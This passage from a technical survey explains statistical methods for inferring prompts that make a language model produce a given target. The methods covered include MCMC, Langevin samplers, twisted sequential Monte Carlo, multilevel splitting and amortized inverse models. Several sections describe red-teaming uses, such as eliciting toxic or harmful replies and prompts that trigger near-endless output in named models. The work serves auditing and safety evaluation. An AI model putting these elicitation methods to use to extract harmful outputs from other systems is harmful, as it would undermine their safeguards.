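The optimizer tests a batch of promising tokens and keeps the best, whereas MHIS draws one at random, computes the new prompt's actual score and gradient, and uses the ratio r to accept or reject the new prompt. The prior for the old and new tokens again cancels. If the score were a sum of separate contributions from each token, the gradient's estimates would be exact and r would always be 1. Rejections therefore come entirely from errors in the estimates. In a real network, these errors are large when the effect of one token depends on the others.

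Wu and Hilton ran 32 parallel chains for each target token, starting each chain from a random draw from the prior. They discarded the first 1,024 steps of each chain and kept the next 2,048, which gave 65,536 samples per token. They judged the method by the accuracy of its probability estimates, and it was the best of their four methods on the largest of three small models.

Wu and Hilton's independent-token priors make the proposal easy to compute, since pᵢ doesn't depend on the rest of the prompt. With a language model as the prior, changing one token also changes the probability of every later token. The gradient would then have to account for the log-prior of the rest of the prompt as well as the elicitation probability. They suggest using a separate generative model to define the inputs, but leave this to future work.

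### Rewriting the whole prompt

Another way to avoid broken sentences is to change more of the text at once. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) does this for a model's answers. Its sampler picks a random position, regenerates everything after it and accepts or rejects the result. If this method were used on prompts of a fixed length, and the prior generated each new ending, the prior would cancel from the acceptance ratio and leave r = p(y|x′)/p(y|x). Every candidate would be fluent, but the prior would generate the endings without using the target, so most candidates for a rare target would fail, much as they do in rejection sampling.

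A language model can also propose a rewrite of the whole prompt. *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation* (2023) used this kind of proposal for ordinary sentences, with Flan-T5-XXL producing a paraphrase at each step. *Textual Bayes* (2025), by Ross, Vouitsis and colleagues, applied the idea to instructions for chatbots. It treated prompt learning as a sampling problem a year before Nando Tezoh and colleagues, who write that, to their knowledge, they were the first to do so.

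*Textual Bayes* infers the prompt that a model reads before each question, given a set of correct answers to training questions. A prompt's prior is the probability that a language model writes it when asked for a prompt that meets a written list of requirements. *Textual Bayes* proposes new prompts with TextGrad, a tool in which a language model criticizes a prompt and then revises it. The revisions are meant to meet the requirements and do well on the training questions. Each one then goes through the usual accept-or-reject step, with the q factors included.

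Calculating r exactly would take too much computation, so they approximate almost every part of it. At each step, they estimate the elicitation probability from a single training question and raise it to a power tuned for performance, so the sampler targets a tempered posterior. When the model reasons before answering, they use one sample of its reasoning instead of averaging over all possible reasoning. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the models they were prompting, didn't provide the necessary probabilities, so they used those from a 70-billion-parameter open model. They estimate the q factors in the same way. To keep the method simple, they don't use a modified acceptance test designed for estimates from small batches of data.

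The chains were also short. Two of the three experiments used 60 steps and the third used 20, and each chain supplied ten prompts. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition for American high school students, GPT-4o got 15.0% right with the sampled prompts, 11.9% with the last prompt from an ordinary TextGrad run of the same length, and 9.0% with a fixed prompt. These results show that the procedure finds useful and varied instructions, but not that it samples them in proportion to their probability under any posterior, and with this many approximations in r it almost certainly doesn't.

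The hardest factor to estimate is q(x|x′), the probability that the language model would generate the old prompt x word for word when given the new prompt x′. Some methods leave it out. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) samples hypotheses written in plain language and accepts or rejects each rewrite using only the likelihood ratio. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) compares only the rewards of two tasks, and states that exact Metropolis–Hastings would also need a factor for the prior and the proposals.

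The distribution sampled by such a shortened rule depends on the rewriting model. Suppose that repeated rewriting with no rejections would converge to some distribution m(x), with rewrites between any two texts then equally frequent in both directions. Accepting rewrites by the likelihood ratio then gives samples in proportion to m(x) × p(y|x). The method therefore has m(x) as its prior, which comes from the rewriting model and which nobody chose or can easily write down. If rewrites aren't equally frequent in both directions, this result doesn't hold.

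### Langevin dynamics and soft tokens

Langevin dynamics changes every position at once. The method is common for images and sound, where each pixel or sound level is a number that can change by a small amount. It uses the energy E(x), the negative logarithm of the unnormalized probability, so that probable points have low energy. For prompts, E(x) = −log p(x) − log p(y|x). Each step moves a little way downhill and then adds random noise:

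x ← x − η∇E(x) + √(2η) ε,

where η is the step size, ∇E is the gradient of the energy and ε is standard Gaussian noise. *Parallel and Flexible Sampling from Autoregressive Models via Langevin Dynamics* (2021) uses this form. The size of the noise is important. Without any noise the procedure is gradient descent, which ends at a single low point. With noise of this size and small enough steps, the chain spends time everywhere in proportion to the probability, if that is a smooth function.

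Text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, so *COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) replaces each token with a soft token, a list of scores that the language model receives as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary. Denamganaï and Subr's optimizer uses a similar replacement, but COLD also adds Langevin noise so that it samples rather than optimizes.

COLD's energy is a weighted sum of terms for whatever the text should satisfy. One measures fluency, and another measures how probable some fixed later text becomes. In the example "The __ has eight legs", the second term favors "spider" in the gap. In one of their tasks, Qin and colleagues gave the method the first and last sentences of a story and had it write the middle. A prompt with a fixed continuation has the same form, with the target as the last sentence and nothing before the gap. The energy becomes

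E = −a × fluency(x) − b × log p(y|x),

and if the fluency term were exactly log p(x), the distribution would be the tempered posterior with exponents a and b.

At each position, the fluency term compares the soft token with the model's full set of next-token probabilities and is highest when the two match. A position that has settled on one word therefore scores badly unless the model was almost certain of that word. The log-prior of a real prompt has no such penalty.

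Qin and colleagues ran 2,000 steps with a step size of 0.1. They then converted the soft sequence to text from left to right, choosing at each position the token with the highest score in the soft sequence from among the language model's most probable next tokens. Crowdworkers rated the coherence of the completed stories at 2.96 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.87 for an earlier gradient-based method and 2.70 for a model that wasn't given the last sentence. Generating one text took about 34 seconds with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2.

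Qin and colleagues also compared COLD with Mix-and-Match, a sampler that edits real tokens by Metropolis–Hastings, on rewriting story endings to suit a changed beginning. Mix-and-Match's endings stayed close to the originals and fitted the new beginnings worse, which they attribute to its chain getting stuck near the original text. BayesPrompt faces the same risk.

### Why COLD's output is only approximately a sample

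COLD departs from correct sampling in at least two ways. With a step size of 0.1, the standard formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 0.45 at every step. COLD's noise level instead starts at 1 and drops in stages to 0.01, so its late steps are mostly gradient descent. Qin and colleagues describe this as a shift from exploration to optimization. Even with the right noise, a step of finite size introduces an error because the gradient changes along the way. A Metropolis–Hastings decision after each step would remove that error, but COLD doesn't include one.

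The soft tokens cause a bigger problem, because COLD's chain moves through a continuous space in which nearly every point is a mixture that corresponds to no text. How often the chain is near a given real prompt depends on the energy and volume of the mixtures around that prompt, which play no role in the posterior. *Structured Voronoi Sampling* also notes that this relaxation introduces bias. Converting the result to real tokens then alters the text again. In their experiments, Qin and colleagues also drew several texts for each problem and kept the best one, which makes sense for writing stories but would distort a set of posterior samples.

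Du and colleagues measured the effect on a toy language model with two tokens and a simple rule for how neighbouring tokens influence each other, so they could calculate its true distribution. COLD's distribution was far from the true one. They also tested MuCoLa, a 2022 method that takes a Langevin step from a real token's embedding and then rounds to the nearest real embedding. Its distribution was close to the true one for some step sizes, but never exactly right. The sampler from *Structured Voronoi Sampling* was correct on the toy model, but only because the regions around the two tokens are equally large. It also assumes equally large regions for real vocabularies, where their sizes differ.

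### Langevin steps with a correction

Du and colleagues' remedy is to drop the rounding and give every real token a probability of being the next choice. At each position, the probability of moving from a token with embedding e to one with embedding e′ is proportional to

exp(−½ ∇E · (e′ − e) − ‖e′ − e‖ₚᵖ / 2α).

The first term uses the gradient to estimate how much the swap would lower the energy. The second penalizes distant tokens, for which the estimate is unreliable, and α is the step size. The distance measure is adjustable because ordinary Euclidean distance gave low acceptance rates on GPT-2. Every state of the chain is a real text. The proposal probabilities are easy to compute in both directions, so the sampler can calculate r exactly and make a proper Metropolis–Hastings decision.

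This sampler, p-NCG, can change many tokens in one step, which helps at the start, when the text is random. Once the text has some structure, p-NCG proposes at most one change per step, and in about 15% of steps it proposes none. Du and colleagues therefore then switch to a second sampler, which edits one position at a time and always proposes a different token. Its proposal formula resembles that of MHIS with a distance penalty added. They found that without the penalty the acceptance rate falls almost to zero. This suggests that MHIS, which has no penalty, would need one on larger models with a fluent prior.

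They checked convergence on GPT-2 more strictly than Nando Tezoh and colleagues did on Llama. Their target distribution was GPT-2's own, so they could generate 2,000 exact samples directly from the model and compare average energies. Both corrected samplers reached the right average, while MuCoLa's energy fell at first and then settled at a wrong value. Matching the average energy doesn't prove that a chain has covered every kind of text, but the reference value here was computed independently of the chains. Exact samples from a posterior over prompts can't be drawn for this check unless the target output is common enough for rejection sampling.

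The correction also improved the texts. One test was to generate restaurant reviews for a specified type of food, which amounts to sampling from a prior given a class of texts. The combined sampler produced the right type 99% of the time, with a perplexity of 5.2. GPT-2 generating freely had a perplexity of 5.1 but produced the right type only 12% of the time. MuCoLa produced the right type 58% of the time with a perplexity of 33, and the Voronoi sampler did so 92% of the time with a perplexity of 13.9. Each figure is based on 140 sentences of 20 tokens.

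Skipping the correction saves computation, but taking very small steps may not remove the resulting bias. *A Langevin-like Sampler for Discrete Distributions* (2022) proves that the bias of a similar uncorrected sampler vanishes as the steps shrink if the log-probability is a quadratic function of the variables, and stays small if it is nearly quadratic. There is no reason to expect a language model's log-probability to be close to quadratic. Du and colleagues add that even in the quadratic case, the mixing time grows exponentially as the step size goes to zero. Because tokens are discrete, a sampler with a very small step size almost always proposes no change.

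Du and colleagues' method applies directly to the posterior over prompts, with −log p(x) − log p(y|x) as the energy. Their samplers keep the text's length fixed, so using them to sample prompts would require choosing a length in advance or adding Miao and colleagues' insertions and deletions.

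## Sampling by growing many prompts in parallel with sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo writes many prompts in parallel, one token at a time, dropping the unpromising ones and copying the others along the way. It doesn't need a finished draft to start from, unlike a Metropolis–Hastings chain, which may never get far from its draft. It extends a simpler method, importance sampling.

### Importance sampling

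Importance sampling draws prompts from a distribution that is easy to sample, then weights them to correct for the mismatch with the posterior. In the simplest version, the sampler draws K prompts from the prior and weights each one by its elicitation probability, p(y|x). It then picks one of the K prompts with probability proportional to its weight. If K is large enough, the pick is close to an exact posterior sample, because the sampler draws prompts in proportion to p(x) and then picks among them in proportion to p(y|x).

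The sampler improves on rejection sampling only by using the elicitation probability itself instead of a single random reply. In the umbrella example, the 1,003 prompts with a real chance of producing the target have a combined prior of about 10⁻¹¹. The sampler therefore needs about 90 billion draws to find one of them, while rejection sampling needs more than a trillion for each prompt it accepts. In any feasible run, nearly every weight is close to zero. The sampler still returns a prompt, because its choice depends only on the ratios between weights. It favors the best of the prompts it drew, even if none of them is likely to produce the target.

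The standard diagnostic is the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It equals K when all weights are equal and falls to about 1 when one weight is much larger than the rest. It is calculated only from the prompts that the sampler drew, so it is high even if all of them are equally poor.

The alternative is to draw from a better distribution q(x), called the proposal, and use the weight p(x) × p(y|x) / q(x). If q were the posterior, every weight would equal p(y). Wu and Hilton estimate the rates of rare output tokens this way, with the Markov chain of their MHIS sampler supplying the proposal. Their second method, ITGIS, also uses gradients to choose the proposal but treats each token position independently (Alignment Research Center, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*). Both have trouble with the rarest tokens. Such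 searches often fail to find a single input that triggers the target, and the estimate is then zero (Parulekar and Liu, 2026, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*).

### Weighting and copying partial prompts

Sequential Monte Carlo applies the weights while the prompts are still growing. It keeps K partial prompts, called particles. At each step it adds a token to every particle, weights each one, and resamples K particles in proportion to the weights. It samples with replacement, so a particle with a high weight can appear several times in the new set and one with a low weight will often disappear. The method therefore uses more of its computation on promising prompts than importance sampling, which also finishes the bad ones.

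Sequential Monte Carlo works well when each step brings some evidence. Engineers use it to track moving objects, where each step brings a new radar reading to compare the particles with. For prompts, the only evidence is the target, which the model produces after the last prompt token. Until then, particles drawn from the prior all have the same weight, so the method reduces to importance sampling.

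The probability of the target right after an unfinished prompt can be a poor measure of how good the finished prompt will be. For example, "It looks like" is a poor prompt for "Take an umbrella." but is also the start of a good one. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in sampling toxic stories. A toxicity classifier mostly measures how toxic a text already is, and gives little indication of where an innocent opening will lead. When this score alone determined which partial stories to copy, the average estimate of how often toxic stories occur was off by 50%. Using the model's hidden states for the early part of each story reduced the error to between 1% and 4%.

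### The ideal score for a partial prompt

A twist function estimates how promising a partial prompt is, given its possible continuations. Statisticians had already used twist functions for years when Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to compute them for language models whose output is scored only once it is complete. They describe the method in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*.

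What the twist should be follows from Bayes' rule. Write sₜ for the first t tokens of a prompt. The posterior probability that the prompt begins with sₜ is a sum over every way of finishing it:

p(sₜ|y) = Σ p(sₜ) × p(rest|sₜ) × p(y|sₜ, rest) / p(y).

Neither p(sₜ) nor p(y) depends on the rest, so both can move outside the sum:

p(sₜ|y) = p(sₜ) × ψₜ(sₜ) / p(y), where ψₜ(sₜ) = Σ p(rest|sₜ) × p(y|sₜ, rest).

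The ideal twist ψₜ(sₜ) is therefore the elicitation probability averaged over the prior's completions of sₜ, or the chance that the model outputs the target if the prior finishes the prompt. For an empty prompt, it equals p(y). For any partial prompt, it equals the average of the ideal twists one token later, weighted by the prior's next-token probabilities.

Computing it exactly is out of the question. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019), a tutorial, warns that finding the ideal twists can be as hard as finding the posterior. Samplers therefore use approximate twists, and they can do so safely because of the form of the weights. If the sampler draws token xₜ from a proposal q, the weight for that step is

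wₜ = [p(xₜ|sₜ₋₁) / q(xₜ|sₜ₋₁)] × [ψₜ(sₜ) / ψₜ₋₁(sₜ₋₁)].

The twist of the empty prompt is 1, and the last step uses the true elicitation probability p(y|x) in place of ψₜ. When the weights along a finished prompt are multiplied, the intermediate twists cancel, leaving p(x) × p(y|x) / q(x), the same weight as in importance sampling. A bad twist makes the sampler drop the wrong particles, so it needs more of them, but the samples still converge to the posterior as K grows.

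### Three particles, two steps

Suppose every prompt has two words, and the second is "advice" or "today" with equal probability. The target is again "Take an umbrella." All the numbers in this example are invented.

| First word | Prior | Elicitation probability with "advice" | With "today" | Ideal twist | Approximate twist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
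| Lunch | 0.4 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Music | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The normalizer is 0.1 × 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.002 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0133, and "Weather advice" has 75% of the posterior.

In the first step, the sampler draws a first word from the prior for each of three particles and gets "Music", "Lunch" and "Weather". Since the proposal is the prior, the first factor in each weight is 1, and the weights are the approximate twists 0.005, 0.005 and 0.09. Their average is 0.0333. The sampler then draws three new particles from these, choosing "Weather" with probability 90% each time. Suppose it gets "Weather" twice and "Lunch" once.

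In the second step the particles become "Weather advice", "Weather today" and "Lunch advice". Their weights are 0.2/0.09 = 2.22, 0.04/0.09 = 0.44 and 0.003/0.005 = 0.60, with an average of 1.09. Picking one particle in proportion to these weights returns "Weather advice" 68% of the time, "Lunch advice" 18% and "Weather today" 14%. The exact posterior probabilities are 75% for "Weather advice", 5% for "Lunch advice" and 15% for "Weather today". "Lunch advice" gets too much here because its particle happened to survive a draw that usually eliminates it.

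Drawing "Weather" was lucky, since all three particles miss it 73% of the time. When they do, no twist can help, because resampling only copies existing particles.

### Drawing tokens with the twist

A better proposal uses the twist to choose the tokens as well. It draws each token in proportion to p(xₜ|sₜ₋₁) × ψₜ(sₜ), which makes the weights vary less than any other proposal that looks one step ahead. Zhao and colleagues call it the twist-induced proposal. In the example, the three products are 0.009, 0.002 and 0.0025, so each particle starts with "Weather" two times out of three, and at least one of the three particles does so 96% of the time.

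The weight is then the sum of these products over the whole vocabulary, divided by the previous twist. In the first step it is 0.0135 for every particle, whichever word the particle drew. Computing the sum requires a twist for every token in the vocabulary, so Zhao and colleagues designed their network to output them all in one pass, much as a language model outputs next-token probabilities. The final token is an exception because an exact proposal would need the true elicitation probability for each of tens of thousands of possible tokens, and each probability takes a separate run of the model on the target. The sampler therefore uses an approximate twist there too and corrects for it in the final weight.

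### Training the twists

Contrastive twist learning, the training method that Zhao and colleagues introduced, compares two distributions over partial prompts at every length t. One is the true posterior. The other is the distribution implied by the current twists, proportional to p(sₜ) × ψₜ(sₜ). The training minimizes the divergence of the second from the first, and its gradient is the difference between two averages:

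average of ∇log ψₜ over posterior samples − average of ∇log ψₜ over samples from the current twisted distribution.

Each update raises the twist on openings that occur in posterior samples and lowers it on openings that the current twists make likely. When the twists match the posterior, these two effects cancel on average. The method uses this direction of the KL divergence because it heavily penalizes giving low probability to anything the posterior contains. This makes an early mistake less likely to remove openings that would have led to good prompts.

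The first average needs posterior samples, which are what the sampler is supposed to produce. For prompts, exact samples are simple to get: if we draw a prompt from the prior and let the model reply, the prompt is an exact posterior sample given that reply. A twist network that takes the target as an extra input can learn from many such pairs and then be used for any target. However, the pairs cover replies that the model often gives, so a rare target is unlikely to resemble any of them.

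Without exact samples, the twists have to be trained on the sampler's own output, weighted by the true elicitation probabilities. If the early twists never lead to a prompt that works, this output provides no useful training signal. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* describes this problem for outputs that are unlikely under the base model, and eases it by repeatedly retraining the base model toward the target. A prompt sampler could use a model retrained this way as its proposal, but the importance weights would still have to use the original prior. Otherwise the retrained model would become the prior and the posterior would change.

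### Tests on outputs, and one on something like prompts

Zhao and colleagues mostly fixed the prompt and sampled outputs that had a target property. In one experiment, a 33-million-parameter model wrote children's stories that began "Once upon a time, there was a", and the goal was to sample those that a classifier gave more than a 99% chance of being toxic. Finding one by rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts, and importance sampling with the model's own draws generally found none. Learned twists made near-exact sampling possible, and building them into the proposal reduced the number of particles needed by orders of magnitude. Resampling neither helped nor hurt once the proposal included the twists, so most of the gain came from learning a good proposal.

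Their infilling experiment comes closer to prompt inference. The sampler wrote 15 tokens to lead up to a given 10-token continuation, with the model's probability for the continuation as the score. The target distribution is the posterior over prompts of a fixed length, except that one small model supplies both the prior and the likelihood, and a fixed opening precedes the 15 tokens.

Infilling results were much worse than those for toxic stories. The exponential of the KL divergence is how many times less likely a typical posterior sample is under the proposal than under the posterior. This ratio was about 3 for toxic stories with contrastive twists and about 7,000 for infilling, averaged over 2,000 continuations. The best method in the infilling test, distributional policy gradient, trains a model directly on exact posterior samples without using twists, and its ratio was about 130. These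 figures are for single draws, and weighting and resampling many particles would improve on them. The continuations were ordinary text from the model itself, so deliberately rare targets would presumably be harder.

The algorithm needs few changes to sample prompts. The prior replaces the base model, and the elicitation probability replaces the classifier. If prompts vary in length, a particle can also draw the token that ends the user's turn, after which it stops growing.

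Repeated copying is a bigger drawback for prompts than for many other uses. After dozens of resampling steps, all the surviving particles may descend from one or two early ones, so the prompts will share their first words. Someone who wants to see the variety of prompts that could have produced a target needs to do several independent runs or resample only when the effective sample size drops below some limit.

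### Estimating how often the prior produces the target

Sequential Monte Carlo also yields an estimate of the normalizer p(y), the rate at which prompts from the prior produce the target. It is the product over all steps of the average weight:

p(y) ≈ (average w₁) × (average w₂) × … × (average of the final weights).

Each average estimates the ratio of one intermediate distribution's normalizer to the previous one's, and the product of these ratios estimates p(y). With resampling at every step, this estimate is unbiased for any number of particles and any positive twists, so its average over many runs converges to the true value. Auditors can use it to judge how likely ordinary users are to run into the target. The same weights, together with one exact posterior sample, also give an upper bound on log p(y). Ordinary runs give a lower bound, and the gap between the two measures the sampler's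 accuracy.

In the two-word example, the run's estimate is 0.0333 × 1.09 = 0.036, nearly three times the true value of 0.0133. The 73% of runs that miss "Weather" give estimates between 0.001 and 0.003. Unbiased estimates of rare events often follow this pattern, usually too low and occasionally much too high.

Liu and colleagues tested the estimates with the prompt fixed and the outputs varying. For a kind of toxic story with a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, twisted sequential Monte Carlo gave an average estimate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ over 40 runs, but the runs varied widely and 12.5% of them returned exactly zero. On Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the method found no harmful replies in the category of illegal goods, although such replies had a probability of 0.25%. All methods had a budget of 1,024 samples, enough for plain sampling to find two or three such replies on average. Learned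 twists can therefore do worse than no twists when the budget for training them is small.

Their own method, weighted ensemble, needs no training. It draws every token from the original model and, at fixed checkpoints, groups the partial texts, called particles, by their hidden states. Each group then continues with the same number of particles, however little probability it has, and weights on the particles keep each group's total probability unchanged. The estimate is unbiased for any grouping, but bad groups make it useless in practice. With random groups, 91% of runs returned an estimate of zero. With the best groups, the method was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling on the toxic stories.

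Nobody seems to have used weighted ensemble to sample prompts, but it would let a researcher reuse one set of particles for several targets. The particles come from the prior and do not depend on the target, so the researcher could multiply each weight by the elicitation probability for the new target. A twist trained for one target, by contrast, steers particles away from prompts that suit another.

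### Approaching a rare target through easier ones

The particles can also be complete prompts, with the steps running from easy targets to hard ones. Multilevel splitting does this. It needs a score s(x) that says how close a prompt comes to producing the target, and a series of rising thresholds L₁, L₂ and so on up to the final one. The probability of reaching the last threshold is a product of conditional probabilities:

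P(s ≥ L₃) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₃ given s ≥ L₂).

If one in ten prompts passes each level, three levels reach an event with probability one in a thousand, and a sampler can estimate each of these fractions from a modest number of prompts. At each level the sampler drops the prompts below the threshold and copies the rest. To avoid filling the set with duplicates, it then changes the copies with Markov chain steps that never go below the threshold.

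Most applications of this idea to language models do not return prompts. Liu and colleagues describe their earlier method, adaptive multilevel twisted sequential Monte Carlo, as one that holds the prompt fixed and looks for rare outputs. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) also sample outputs in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. They rewrite a story from a random point onward, accept or reject the new ending, and combine runs with different degrees of bias toward hard-to-read text. Parulekar and Liu vary the input, but they run their levels on the network's hidden activations. This avoids the search over tokens and gives a rate for each target token, but it produces no readable prompt, and the estimate is only as accurate as their fitted model of the activations.

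### RARETRAP

RARETRAP, which Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, samples prompts to find ones that make a model write at least 20,000 tokens or repeat itself almost endlessly. It requires access only to the model's replies.

The method starts with a prior over prompts that is easy to explore. Each prompt comes from a list of 200 random numbers, drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution. For each of 40 token positions, the method applies a fixed random rotation to the list, then uses a fixed projection to map the result to a point in the embedding space of a second model, called the surrogate. The projection is chosen so that these points match the center and spread of the surrogate's token embeddings. The token nearest to each point fills that position, and the 40 tokens are decoded into text and sent to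 the model under test. All positions depend on the same 200 numbers, so a small change to the list can change several tokens at once.

The second part is multilevel splitting on these lists. The sampler draws 1,000 lists, runs the prompts, and sets the first threshold so that the top 10% pass. Each of the 100 survivors starts a short Metropolis–Hastings chain. Every step adds small random changes to the numbers and keeps them only if the new reply also clears the threshold. The chains produce 900 new prompts, and the process repeats until the threshold reaches the final target. If this takes k levels and n of the last 1,000 prompts reach the target, the estimate is 0.1ᵏ × n/1,000. If at least 20 of the first 200 prompts reach the target, the sampler stops and reports that fraction.

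In one run on Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, the required repetition score rose from 0.382 to 0.566, then 0.646, and finally 0.99. With three levels and 3,700 replies, the estimated probability of success was 4.1 × 10⁻⁴, so about 410 of the last 1,000 prompts were successes. Plain sampling would have found one or two with the same number of replies. The 410 aren't independent, since they come from 100 starting points.

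Eshra and colleagues ran 40 such evaluations on ten open models, and in 16 of them the first 200 prompts were enough. With prompts from the same prior, the probability of a 20,000-token reply ranged from 0.13% to 100% across the ten models. Two proprietary models reached through an API were also vulnerable, with estimated probabilities of 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort. In four settings where the probability was large enough to check by plain sampling, the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling.

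If a model always picks its most probable token, each prompt either always produces a 20,000-token reply or never does. The probability of such a reply is then 0 or 1 for every prompt, so the posterior is the prior restricted to prompts that produce one. The prompts in RARETRAP's last set that reach the final threshold are therefore an approximate sample from this posterior. The open-model runs all used greedy decoding.

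But most prompts drawn from the prior are strings that no user would type, because the map chooses each token by its position in embedding space and ignores grammar. The rates also change with the surrogate. For one Nvidia model, Nemotron-Nano-9B, the probability of a 20,000-token reply was 55% with the model's own embeddings and 0.9% with those of Qwen3-0.6B. Replacing the projection with a plain random one cut the same model's median reply from the 20,003-token limit to 592 tokens. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the figures as a way to compare models under a shared set of prompts, and say that they don't estimate how often the behavior occurs in use. They also caution that tied scores can bias the estimates and that they have not checked much smaller probabilities.

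The method needs a score that rises gradually as prompts get closer to producing the target output. Reply length works because a prompt that gets a 2,000-token reply is plausibly a step toward one that gets 20,000 tokens. If the target is a fixed sentence and the researcher can only read the replies, there is no gradual score, since nearly all replies will lack the sentence. With access to the model's probabilities, the researcher can use log p(y|x) as the score, but the sampler would still have to weight the prompts that pass a threshold by p(y|x) at the end to get posterior samples.

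## Training a model to produce the samples

Most of the samplers described so far start from scratch for each new target, so a tester checking a thousand unwanted sentences needs a thousand Markov chains or a thousand sets of particles. Amortization instead trains one language model, q(x|y), to generate a prompt x given a target y. After training, sampling a prompt takes about as long as generating any other short text. Li and colleagues add that a model trained this way can learn general ways of eliciting outputs, which a separate search would have to find again for every target.

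The drawback of a trained sampler is that it keeps whatever errors it has when training stops, whereas a Markov chain gets closer to the posterior the longer it runs.

### Learning from the model's own replies

The simplest way to train q needs only text. Researchers draw a prompt x from the prior, have the target model generate a reply y, and repeat this many times. They then train q, a second model, to predict x from y.

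A pair (x, y) turns up with probability p(x) × p(y|x), which by Bayes' rule equals p(y) × p(x|y). Among all the saved pairs that share a reply y, the prompts therefore occur in their posterior proportions. Training maximizes the average of log q(x|y) over the pairs, and

average of log q(x|y) = −[average over y of KL(p(x|y) ‖ q(x|y))] − [average entropy of the posterior].

The entropy term doesn't depend on q, and the KL divergence is zero only when q matches the posterior. With enough pairs and a large enough network, q becomes the exact posterior for every reply that can occur. Training doesn't require computing the normalizer, or even an elicitation probability.

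The guarantee is of little use for a rare target because the average over y weights each reply by its probability. The same is true of twists trained on such pairs.

The argument also assumes that the model samples its replies at random. Li and colleagues use greedy decoding in the supervised stage of their training, so each prompt has one reply, and q learns the prior restricted to prompts whose greedy reply is the given output. In the umbrella example, suppose "Take an umbrella." is the most probable reply to the apt question but not to any of the thousand ordinary ones. The apt question then gets 91% of the samples and the copying prompt 9%. The ordinary questions get none, although they make up over half of the posterior for a chatbot that samples. The result is correct only for a chatbot that always decodes greedily.

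To invert Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, Suhail and colleagues have it generate a 256-token text starting from each token in its vocabulary, with new texts on every pass through the vocabulary. They reverse these texts and train an inverse model of the same size on them from scratch. Cutting a text at any point gives a prompt and its continuation, so each text supplies many training pairs.

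Their decoding settings change the prior, however. The first token is uniform over the vocabulary, and each later token is one of the model's five most probable, so a prompt with an unexpected word in the middle never occurs in this data. They then fine-tune the inverse model on 400 real user prompts with the model's replies, which moves the prior toward what people type. On 100 held-out prompts, the inverse model's exact-match score was 65, compared with 25 for the best version of an earlier trained inverter. This score measures recovery of the original prompt, not whether the other candidates are sampled in the right proportions.

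### Why ordinary text gives a different posterior

Suhail and colleagues avoid training the inverse model on existing text, which is plentiful and would be easier to use, because the model would then learn how prompts and replies go together in the dataset instead of how the target model connects them. By Bayes' rule, it would learn a posterior proportional to p_text(x) × p_text(y|x), where both factors describe the people who wrote the text.

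A chatbot usually says "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" in response to a request that the company has trained it to refuse, but in novels and on web pages the sentence might follow a question to a shop assistant. A reverse model trained on web text would therefore suggest questions for a shop assistant, which the chatbot would answer rather than refuse.

Li and colleagues contrast their work with earlier reverse models for the same reason. BayesPrompt's reverse model was also trained on ordinary question–answer pairs, but it only supplies drafts and proposals, and the Metropolis–Hastings steps use the forward model's probabilities.

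### The variational objective

For a target too rare to turn up among sampled replies, researchers can train q on the target itself. The sampler proposes prompts, and the training procedure scores them with

L(q) = average over x drawn from q of [log p(y|x) + log p(x) − log q(x|y)].

The term log p(y|x) rewards prompts that are likely to elicit y, and log p(x) rewards fluent prompts. The term −log q(x|y) rewards variety, because a sampler that keeps returning the same prompt gives it a high probability, which makes the term small. The average of this term over prompts sampled from q is the entropy of q.

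By Bayes' rule, p(x) × p(y|x) = p(y) × p(x|y). Substituting this into the logarithms gives

L(q) = log p(y) + average of [log p(x|y) − log q(x|y)] = log p(y) − KL(q ‖ posterior).

Since log p(y) is the same for every q, raising L is the same as lowering the divergence from the posterior, so training again doesn't require computing the normalizer p(y). L can never exceed log p(y), so statisticians call it the evidence lower bound. L equals log p(y) only when q is the posterior.

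This divergence is the reverse of the one that contrastive twist learning and training on pairs minimize, so it doesn't heavily penalize missing a plausible prompt. The variational objective averages over q's samples, and a prompt that q never draws adds nothing to the average. If q matches the posterior's proportions on some prompts and gives the rest zero probability, the divergence is only −log of the posterior probability of the prompts it covers.

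In the umbrella example, a sampler that returns only the apt question and the copying prompt misses 56% of the posterior and receives a penalty of 0.8. Returning only the copying prompt raises the penalty to 2.2. A sampler that returns the gibberish string one time in ten and is otherwise exact receives a penalty of 3.8. The objective therefore does well at removing unreadable prompts but only weakly discourages a sampler from dropping modes, which are separate groups of probable prompts.

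The best possible q is still the posterior, including all its modes. But training estimates everything from prompts that q draws, so once q stops drawing ordinary questions, the samples provide no evidence that those questions would have scored well.

A sampler q that generates prompts from left to right also gives the probability of each one, so it can serve as the proposal in importance sampling. The importance weights correct wrong proportions among the prompts that q draws, but they can't make up for prompts that q almost never draws.

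*VERA* (Lochab, Yan et al., 2025) applies this objective to harmful behaviors. A small language model is trained to write prompts from a description of the behavior, and the same model before training is the prior. The method uses only the target model's replies, so it can't compute p(y|x) and instead uses a judge's score, between 0 and 1, for a single reply. Each update draws a batch of prompts and shifts probability toward those with high scores.

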